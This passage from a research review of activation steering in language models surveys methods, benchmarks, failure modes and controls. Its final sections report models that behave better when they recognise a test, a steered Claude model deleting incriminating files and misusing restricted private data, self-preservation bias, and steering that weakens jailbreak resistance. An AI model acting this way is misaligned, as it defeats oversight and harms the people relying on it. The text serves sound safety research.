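A vector from one pair carries all the quirks of those two prompts, so contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages over hundreds of pairs. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Sycophancy was the exception, since adding its vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60. Raj later found that the average effect was 12 percentage points on new questions, almost the same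 as on the questions used to choose the layer and strength. In the same tests, random vectors of equal length had almost no effect.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, treated reading a concept and controlling it as parts of one research programme. To read a concept, they looked for the main direction along which paired activations differ. To control it, they introduced contrast vectors. The model processes each new input under two opposite instructions, and the difference between the two sets of activations becomes the vector for that input. This worked better than a fixed vector but took more than three times the computation, so they also trained small add-on matrices to reproduce the effect permanently.

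They used these matrices to reduce power-seeking and immoral behavior by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in text-based adventure games. Over 30 games, the model's immorality score fell modestly, from 100.2 to 93.5, as did its power score, from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed (19.5 to 19.4). Strictly speaking, training the matrices is a form of fine-tuning with steered activations as the target.

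All of these methods require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues instead had a program find the directions, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each d is a direction, or feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and large values of f, so most of the f's are zero. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

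The experimenter steers by holding one f at a chosen value. This is the steering formula with α equal to the chosen value minus the feature's existing value. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it. Anthropic reports that when Templeton and colleagues set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. In May 2024, the company put a steered version online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. According to Anthropic, a user who asked how to spend $10 could expect advice to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

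A less famous feature from the same dictionaries, active on code for functions that add numbers, is more informative about reasoning. The team gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the addition feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3, then explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. This explanation was wrong about the code but fitted the altered computation well.

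A feature's label comes from the text that activates it, but the label can be a poor guide to what the feature does when someone turns it up. Anthropic found that turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised a measure of gender bias by 10% over the safe range of strengths, and a measure of age bias by 13%.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues went back to differences of means and automated the choice of prompts. A language model takes the name and description of a character trait and writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its opposite, and questions likely to bring it out. The vector is the difference between the average activations over responses given under the two kinds of instructions. For evil, sycophancy and making things up, the further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more the model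 showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

That makes the vectors useful for predicting side effects of training. Chen and colleagues could also reduce these side effects by adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning.

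### Steering written reasoning

A steering vector can change a chain of thought as well as an answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions behind behaviors that are much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. These include backtracking, where the model abandons an approach and tries another, and expressing uncertainty. They used three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

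The models wrote chains for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in which each habit appeared. To get the backtracking vector, the team averaged the activations over the backtracking passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, since that is where the model would turn to backtracking. They then estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities, and chose the layer with the largest effect, skipping early layers where the vector closely resembled the vectors for particular words. The chosen layer for backtracking was 12 in the Llama-based model and 29 in the larger Qwen-based one, which is later relative to the model's depth, as in Raj's results.

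On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a habit made that habit more frequent in all three models, and subtracting it made the habit rarer. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped somewhat, which makes sense because a model often writes that it is unsure just before it changes course.

The backtracking vector seems to act on something earlier in the computation than the choice of word, rather than simply making words like "wait" more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested this with a vector made from the activations of a base model, which had no training in reasoning. The vector made the reasoning model backtrack, even though it did not favour backtracking words when the team converted it directly into token scores. Vectors from later layers did favour those words, but were worse at steering. Because the effective vector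 came from the base model, training for reasoning seems to have put an existing direction to a new use.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text showed each habit, not whether the model reconsidered anything. Boppana and colleagues found that in ordinary chains of thought, written changes of mind usually accompany a real shift in the answer the model favours. Steering could produce the words without the shift. Jia and Mu tried to control how a model dealt with a mistake by adding a single direction and failed, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

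Steering a chain of thought, unlike steering a one-word answer, has an effect that lasts after the experimenter stops adding the vector. Once the model has written "Wait, perhaps that's wrong", that sentence is part of the input to every later pass.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering. Panickssery and colleagues compared a steering vector, a system prompt asking for the behaviour, and both together. They measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

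| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

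The vector beat the prompt on four of seven behaviours, and combining the two worked best on five. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached high accuracy, but for sycophancy only the vector's effect carried over to open-ended answers. Making the vector also took less compute, since it needs no training.

Steering did much worse in a larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 concepts on two small Gemma models. A judge scored each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For example, a model that responded to a tax question with fluent praise for the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0 because it didn't follow the instruction. The table also shows how well each method detects a concept, measured as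 the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

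Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method but were nearly useless for steering. Zou and colleagues had also found, on a smaller scale, that the direction that best classified scenarios as good or bad hardly changed what the model wrote. Steering requires a direction that the model's later layers use, and they may not use the direction a probe finds.

The low score for SAE features may be partly a labelling problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and got close to the LoRA score. This method loses some of the appeal of SAEs, which was that nobody had to choose the concepts beforehand.

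The two comparisons produced different results partly because they tested different tasks. Panickssery and colleagues needed the vector to shift probability between two letters, while Wu and colleagues needed a fluent, relevant response that also included an arbitrary concept. Chat models are trained to follow requests of that second kind, and prompting does much worse on models without that training. In Turner and colleagues' toxicity test, a prompt raised OPT's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while the vector lowered it.

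A prompt is usually the better choice for someone who only wants to change a chat model's behavior, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have. Steering is useful for research because it changes the model's computation without adding any text. An instruction to be honest also indicates that someone is interested in the model's honesty, which may itself affect the response.

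## What a steering experiment shows

Adding the corrigibility vector made Llama 2 considerably more likely to give corrigible answers. It is tempting to conclude that the vector is Llama 2's own representation of corrigibility, but several steps lie between the result and that conclusion. Call the vector v, the measured behaviour B and the concept C:

1. Adding v changes B.
2. The change is specific to C, and doesn't come from something else that v carries.
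3. The model itself uses v for C when nobody is steering it.
4. So the experiment reveals how the model thinks about C.

A probe shows only that the activations carry information about C, which can be detected almost as well from the text alone in some cases. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested a classifier that only counted the words in a text, without using the model's activations. It scored 0.914 for detecting concepts, against 0.940 for probes. Steering adds causal evidence, because the output can change only if the later layers respond to v. But the experimenter added v, so neither method shows that the model was using v before she intervened.

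Better detection doesn't necessarily bring better steering. When Wu and colleagues picked SAE features by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, and found that features chosen only for tracking a tag often pushed the model's text towards that topic too. This surprised them, since a correlation doesn't guarantee an effect.

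### Opposite effects on some prompts

Early papers mostly reported average effects. In 2024 Tan and colleagues looked at individual prompts and found that steering did little on some of them or even backfired. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that some behaviours hardly responded and that vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

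Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, one for each behaviour. For each question they calculated

$$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$$

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the softmax. If steering works, m goes up. On about a third of the questions it went down. The share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. An average can easily hide this. If a vector raises m by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the average gain is still 1.5.

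Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first was how closely the activation differences for individual pairs of answers agreed in direction, because if they scatter, v may fit hardly any of them. The second was how well the activations for the two answers separated along v. They formed distinct clusters for behaviours that steered well and overlapping clusters for the others.

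More data of the same kind wouldn't do much to reduce the remaining failures, because vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were already almost identical. Braun concludes that a fixed shift is too simple to approximate representations that are often non-linear. That fits the results, but the differences could also be scattered because a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with a good direction of its own.

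All of this comes from one fairly old model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other techniques (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement from steering, and some got worse. Because the techniques were different, these results don't directly measure how often contrastive vectors fail, but they are a good reason not to assume that a success on two or three models will carry over to the next one.

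### A plain prompt as the yardstick

A steering effect can be real and still account for little of what a model can do. Comparing steering with prompting gives some idea of how little. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for steering with difference of means stayed at about 0.24.

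Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, but not closed it on every test. Steering with Jørgensen and Hansen's better-labelled features still did worse than prompting, which also improved when the labels were simpler. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in products. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that scores 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than difference of means on AxBench. Prompting still scores higher on that benchmark, but the new method does better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

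These comparisons are more useful for choosing a tool than for the argument about representation. A strong vector might work through a mechanism the model never uses without steering, and a weak one could still be a small part of how the model handles C.

### Side effects close to the target

Most steering studies either check for side effects only on fluency or exam scores, or don't check at all. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes the existing tests as fragmented, and AxBench covers only fluency and whether the response follows the instruction. To show that v is specific to C, an experimenter also has to test behaviours that are easy to confuse with C.

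Goyal and Daumé did this for over-refusal in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A good vector would make the model answer that question and still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. They tried five methods on four models and trained each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Then they put a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the harmful requests. The table shows the results for difference of means, before and after steering.

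| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The vector seems to weaken refusal in general, but this shows only under jailbreaks, in the last column. The other columns make it look fairly specific to over-refusal. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for all 20 combinations of model and method. It fell even with the method that removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusal.

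So the support for a claim of specificity depends on which other behaviours the experimenter checked. Goyal and Daumé had to change the conditions as well as the behaviour to find the problem.

### What the model does without steering

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used prompts to see what steering leaves out, because a model that follows an instruction is at least running normally. They had a model write a response under an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran it on the same response with and without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations at each token is what the instruction contributes there.

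It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, so even if it has the right direction, it doesn't reproduce what the model does. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a steering method that sets its own strength at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here z is the steering direction, and training chooses w and b so that the method imitates the instruction's effect. The method did better than existing steering methods, and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on persona steering. This is decent evidence that the varying strength is part of how the model works. But the assumption of a single direction didn't suit every instruction.

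Some evidence suggests that steering vectors act through mechanisms the model already has. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that several methods of steering refusal work through largely the same circuit, or set of connections between the model's parts. The methods diverge at some attention heads, however, and a vector that represents refusal well at some heads may represent its opposite at others. The model may also use a different circuit when it refuses without being steered.

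Another difficulty is that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where J is a matrix that describes how each output score responds to small changes in the activation. If some other vector u has no effect on the output (Ju = 0), then v + u steers exactly as v does. Suppose the later layers ignored the third number in an activation. Then (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −7) would steer identically, and no test of the model's behaviour could tell the experimenter which one the model uses.

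The proof holds only under this linear approximation, and the experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to v and found negligible differences in behaviour, but that is a weak test if v is much longer than 1. They also compared v with a vector extracted by another method. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two pointed about 123 degrees apart and gave similar results. That could mean that very different vectors work equally well or that neither had much effect, and comparing the two vectors with each other can't show which.

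Braun and colleagues have better evidence for the same point. They made vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors from all seven raised m by similar amounts on average. But the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At most one of two such different vectors can be *the* direction for a behaviour, and we can't tell which from their effects.

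### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost never puts a model in a state that a prompt could have produced. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous.
2. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. All the prompts together therefore produce a finite set of points in a continuous space.
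3. Steering moves an activation from one of these points to somewhere else. To land exactly on another point, v would have to equal the difference between the two.
4. A vector from a difference of means depends on the model's weights, so such a coincidence would require the weights to satisfy an exact equation. Weights that start out random have zero probability of doing so, and ordinary training preserves this.

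An experimenter could cheat by choosing the steering vector v so that the activation matches one particular point. Mishra and colleagues show that the match would then almost surely fail at the next token.

The proof requires smooth functions inside the MLPs and weights that begin with random values from an ordinary distribution. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. (The experiments gave the same result in a model with heavy rounding, but the theorem doesn't cover it.)

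The more important limitation is that the theorem concerns only exact matches. It would apply equally to a vector a billionth as long as v, which nobody would expect to put the model in a strange state. The theorem doesn't show how far steering takes the model from its normal states, which Mishra and colleagues could test only on three small models. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, which were far from anything a single token could produce. When they picked the nearest tokens anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if it had not been steered.

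Prompts can also produce the same behaviour as steering through different internal states. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or more examples of harmful answers before a harmful request, a Llama model began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than when it saw no examples. Making the response begin with "Here" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 16% to 96% in one small Llama model, close to the 98% that steering reached. In a model specially trained to resist attacks, this opening never worked, but steering succeeded 91% of the time. A developer therefore can't infer from a successful steering attack that customers could get the same result with a prompt.

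The proof weakens the argument about representation less than it might seem to, because the model could still use the steering direction all the time even though the steered state is new. If a model represents corrigibility along v and an experimenter adds more of v, no prompt produces the resulting state, but the experimenter created it by increasing something the model uses. The proof does rule out treating a steered run as a replay of something the model does on its own.

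### A direction for consciousness that wasn't

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) investigates why language models treat spiritual claims so differently from natural ones. Kim and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that steering a model towards claiming to be conscious also made it attribute minds to natural things and express more supernatural belief. If so, their steering vector might help explain Guan's results.

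Guan followed their method on two open-weight models. She built the vector from a public set of paired examples, in which one answer claims consciousness and the other denies it. As a basic check, she asked the steered model to rate from 0 to 9 how far it has mental attributes such as feelings. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ratings were 3.5 points higher when she added the vector than when she subtracted it. Steering didn't affect the model's general knowledge, so the vector hadn't simply broken the model. By the usual standards, this is a successful steering vector for consciousness.

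Guan also asked about attributes that a language model plainly doesn't have and that have nothing to do with minds, such as a passport or a driver's licence. Those ratings rose by 3.4 points. Let s be the part of the shift that comes from affirming anything at all about oneself, and c the part that is specific to mental attributes:

$$s + c = 3.5, \qquad s = 3.4, \qquad \text{so } c = 0.1$$

Almost all of the effect was therefore a tendency for the model to say yes to questions about itself. The limits of the scale might hide some of c, but there is no sign of a large effect. The second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

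The problem came from the paired examples. Nearly all of them concern mental attributes, so an answer that claims consciousness also affirms something about the model, while an answer that denies it doesn't. Subtracting one from the other leaves both differences in the vector. Testing only mental attributes, however many, will miss this, because either difference would raise the ratings. Comparing against a random vector wouldn't have exposed it either. The random vector would probably have done very little, which would have made the consciousness vector look more special.

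Better examples could separate claiming consciousness from affirming things in general. One answer might be "I am conscious but have no passport" and its partner "I have a passport but am not conscious". Each affirms one thing and denies another, so the affirmation largely cancels out in the subtraction.

Guan tested the vector on the original question in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it raised belief in spiritual claims by 38 points on a 100-point scale, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' explanation. It also raised belief in ordinary natural claims by 22 points, and a third of the replies never reached an answer. Subtracting the vector lowered belief in natural claims by 22 points, while belief in spiritual claims was already too close to zero to fall. Guan sensibly drew no conclusion about mechanism. The tests don't show that Kim and colleagues were wrong, since their models and checks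 may differ, but a general willingness to agree is now a serious alternative to their explanation.

### The controls an experiment needs

Each of the following controls tests a different rival to the claim that v represents C.

| Control | Rival explanation | What counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors as long as v | Any push of that size changes B | Random vectors leave B alone |
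| Contrasts that differ only in C | v carries something that accompanied C in the examples | A vector from the matched contrasts still changes B |
| Unrelated and neighbouring behaviours | v makes the model agree or comply in general | The other behaviours stay the same |
| Removing v from unsteered runs | The later layers respond to v, but the model doesn't normally use it | B becomes weaker |

Removing v is the most direct test of whether the model uses it in ordinary operation. This test needs its own control, because removing any direction might impair the model somewhat. It can also miss a direction the model does use, if another pathway can compensate. Even a vector that passes every test in the table may be only one part of how the model handles C.

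McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such controls in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They had found that a steered model sometimes corrects itself, and they wanted to know which SAE features were involved. Setting 26 candidate features to zero cut the rate at which the model restarted its answer from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features did not reduce the rate, and the effect also appeared on prompts they hadn't used to find the candidates. They concluded only that these features help produce the corrections. They declined to call them detectors of off-topic text because about half were more active when the text was on topic.

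### Models that notice or resist

Models sometimes correct themselves while being steered, which complicates any steering experiment. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects while turning up an irrelevant feature at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability and began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. The four smaller models did so in under 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 runs without steering.

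Much of this comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and nearly always succeeded. But reading doesn't explain everything, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a correction than it did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. Telling the model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself drifting raised the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%.

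The 3.8% rate is low, but it counts only recoveries the model announces, so silent ones might be more common. Llama-3.3-70B dates from December 2024. The smaller models differ from it in training and design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't establish that resistance grows with size.

Noticing an added vector is a separate ability. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it stood for. Before this training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model reported 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven gave a false alarm. However, they had mostly learned to recognise one family of directions, and one model missed almost all vectors extracted by quite different methods.

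The training didn't help the models resist steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers, they succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. This is partly because the untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. Experimenters still have a problem if a model can detect steering, because a change in B might be a response to the intervention and not to C.

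The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* is more pessimistic. Steering works only at strengths high enough to change the model's answer but too low to ruin its output, and the post argues that this range will disappear as models improve. Its author tried to make Google's Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models could be steered into the error, but the largest became incoherent before making it. The test used one simple method and a handful of questions, and commenters recommended steering at more layers or with better vectors. The author suspects that large models store well-known facts redundantly, which would make it unusually hard to steer them into a false one. If that is right, a vector can fail in a large model even though the model represents the concept, so a failed steering experiment is weak evidence that the representation is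 missing.

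## Steering a model to say what it withholds

A model's activations can contain a fact that its answer denies or leaves out. If a researcher can find a direction in the activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, steering the model along it might make the model state the fact. Researchers have tried this with censored history, hidden instructions, habits learned in fine-tuning, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In each case, steering has to make the answer honest, not just change it.

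### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration on Meta's LLaMA-7B. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Probes on the model's activations could often detect whether a supplied answer was true, and were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it tells. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because judging a supplied answer is easier than producing one, and guessing gets half of the judgments right.

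Their method steers attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention that each add their own vector to the residual stream:

1. Train a probe on each head's output at the end of a question and its answer, with labels for true and false answers.
2. Keep the 48 heads whose probes do best. (The best single head reached 83.3%.)
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones.
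4. Push each head along its direction θ at every token the model writes.

The push is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where x is the head's output, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength, which they set to 15.

The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. With 5% of the questions to learn from, steering raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Fine-tuning reached 36.1%, but putting example answers in the prompt reached 49.5%, and combining steering with the examples added only two more points. Steering helped Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, more, doubling its score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In Vicuna, another such version, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the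 combined score implies that the share of informative ones fell from about 93% to 84%.

Steering along a random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depended on the direction and not just the size of the push. The same directions also raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. But TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular errors, such as a myth about watermelon seeds, and LLaMA hadn't been trained to conceal anything. These results therefore don't show that steering can get a model to reveal what its developers trained it to hide.

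### Censored models as a test

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used such models to test several ways of extracting withheld knowledge. Earlier studies mostly trained a model to keep a secret and then tried to extract it, but an implanted secret may be unusually easy to find. Alibaba's Qwen3 models make false claims about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests in some attempts and answer correctly in others, so they must contain the correct information.

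The team wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test. To get a list of true facts, they sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, kept the claims that came up at least three times, and had a Google model check them. This gave over 1,500 facts, for example that Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008 for his part in Charter 08.

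They built two steering vectors:

- The honesty vector came from a single pair of replies. A system prompt told the model to play down parents' worries about their children, and a user asked whether it was designed to do that. One reply admitted it and the other denied it.
- The facts vector came from 306 pairs in which the model's statement was the same, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Only the instruction before it differed, asking for either accurate or false information.

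Both vectors raised honesty scores by similar amounts on the tuning questions, but only the facts vector reduced false claims, so the team used that one in the test. They sampled ten answers per question and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
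|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuning on honest replies about other subjects | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Steering with the facts vector | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
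| Continuing a plain transcript | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The plain transcript omits the chat format. It shows a "Chinese AI" evading the question, then starts a reply from an "Unbiased AI" for the model to complete.

On the larger model, steering did about as well as the best methods, given standard errors of two to three points. On the smaller model, it did much worse than fine-tuning or the transcript, and the answers still contradicted more than a third of the facts. Results for people who ask a question only once are worse than these pooled figures suggest. Under steering, about a quarter of the larger model's single answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 37%, while the smaller model's share stayed at around 45%.

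These results are good evidence that the models had the knowledge, because none of the methods used material on the censored subjects. A vector made from sentences about whales can't supply the name of a banned manifesto. The results are weaker evidence that steering made the models honest. Removing the refusal direction worked just as well, though it has nothing to do with truth. Putting unrelated chat in the prompt also helped, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. Steering with the facts vector may be one of them, since the pairs used to make the vector differ only in what the user asked for. Probes trained on the same pairs ranked a true TruthfulQA answer above a false one only 61% of the time in the larger model and 53% in the smaller, compared with 50%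 by chance.

The team also tested larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but only with methods that don't need access to activations. For R1, truthful examples in the prompt raised the share of recovered facts from 26.1% to 92.0%, which would leave steering little room to improve.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. To see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise the test, developers can steer its activations to suppress that recognition. Anthropic's September 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the best-known attempt.

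One of Anthropic's tests had 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never took the bad action, and more than 80% of the time it said it was in a test. Anthropic then chose 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation. Anthropic steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

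All 14 made the model mention tests less. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, but many did not. Steering against ten random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never led to misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering. Steering raised the rate of misbehavior from zero to a few percent on a set of research-sabotage scenarios, but the rate stayed at zero on a set about financial crime. Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

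The 8–9% may be behaviour that the model's suspicion had been hiding, but Anthropic also offers other explanations. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With the testing vector suppressed, it deleted them, which suggests that it had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. However, the steered model deleted the files without any written deliberation, which is unusual for its misbehaviour. Steering may therefore have put it in a state where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning. The vectors might also represent something about ethics, not only awareness of tests. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

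The feature for fake or suspicious content still seems open to that objection. A model that is less suspicious in general will be less wary of a dubious request, whether or not it was thinking about tests. In longer simulated audits, suppressing this feature was among the most effective ways to produce bad behaviour. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. In one case it used private data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated the policy. Lowered wariness could explain that case, but confusion doesn't, because the model clearly understood the warning.

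Later results have a similar pattern. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, steering against awareness of being tested made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, hardly changed its measured bias towards self-preservation, while steering towards awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The suppression result may mean little, because the unsteered model used words about being tested in only 0.8% of its responses, so there may have been hardly any awareness to suppress.

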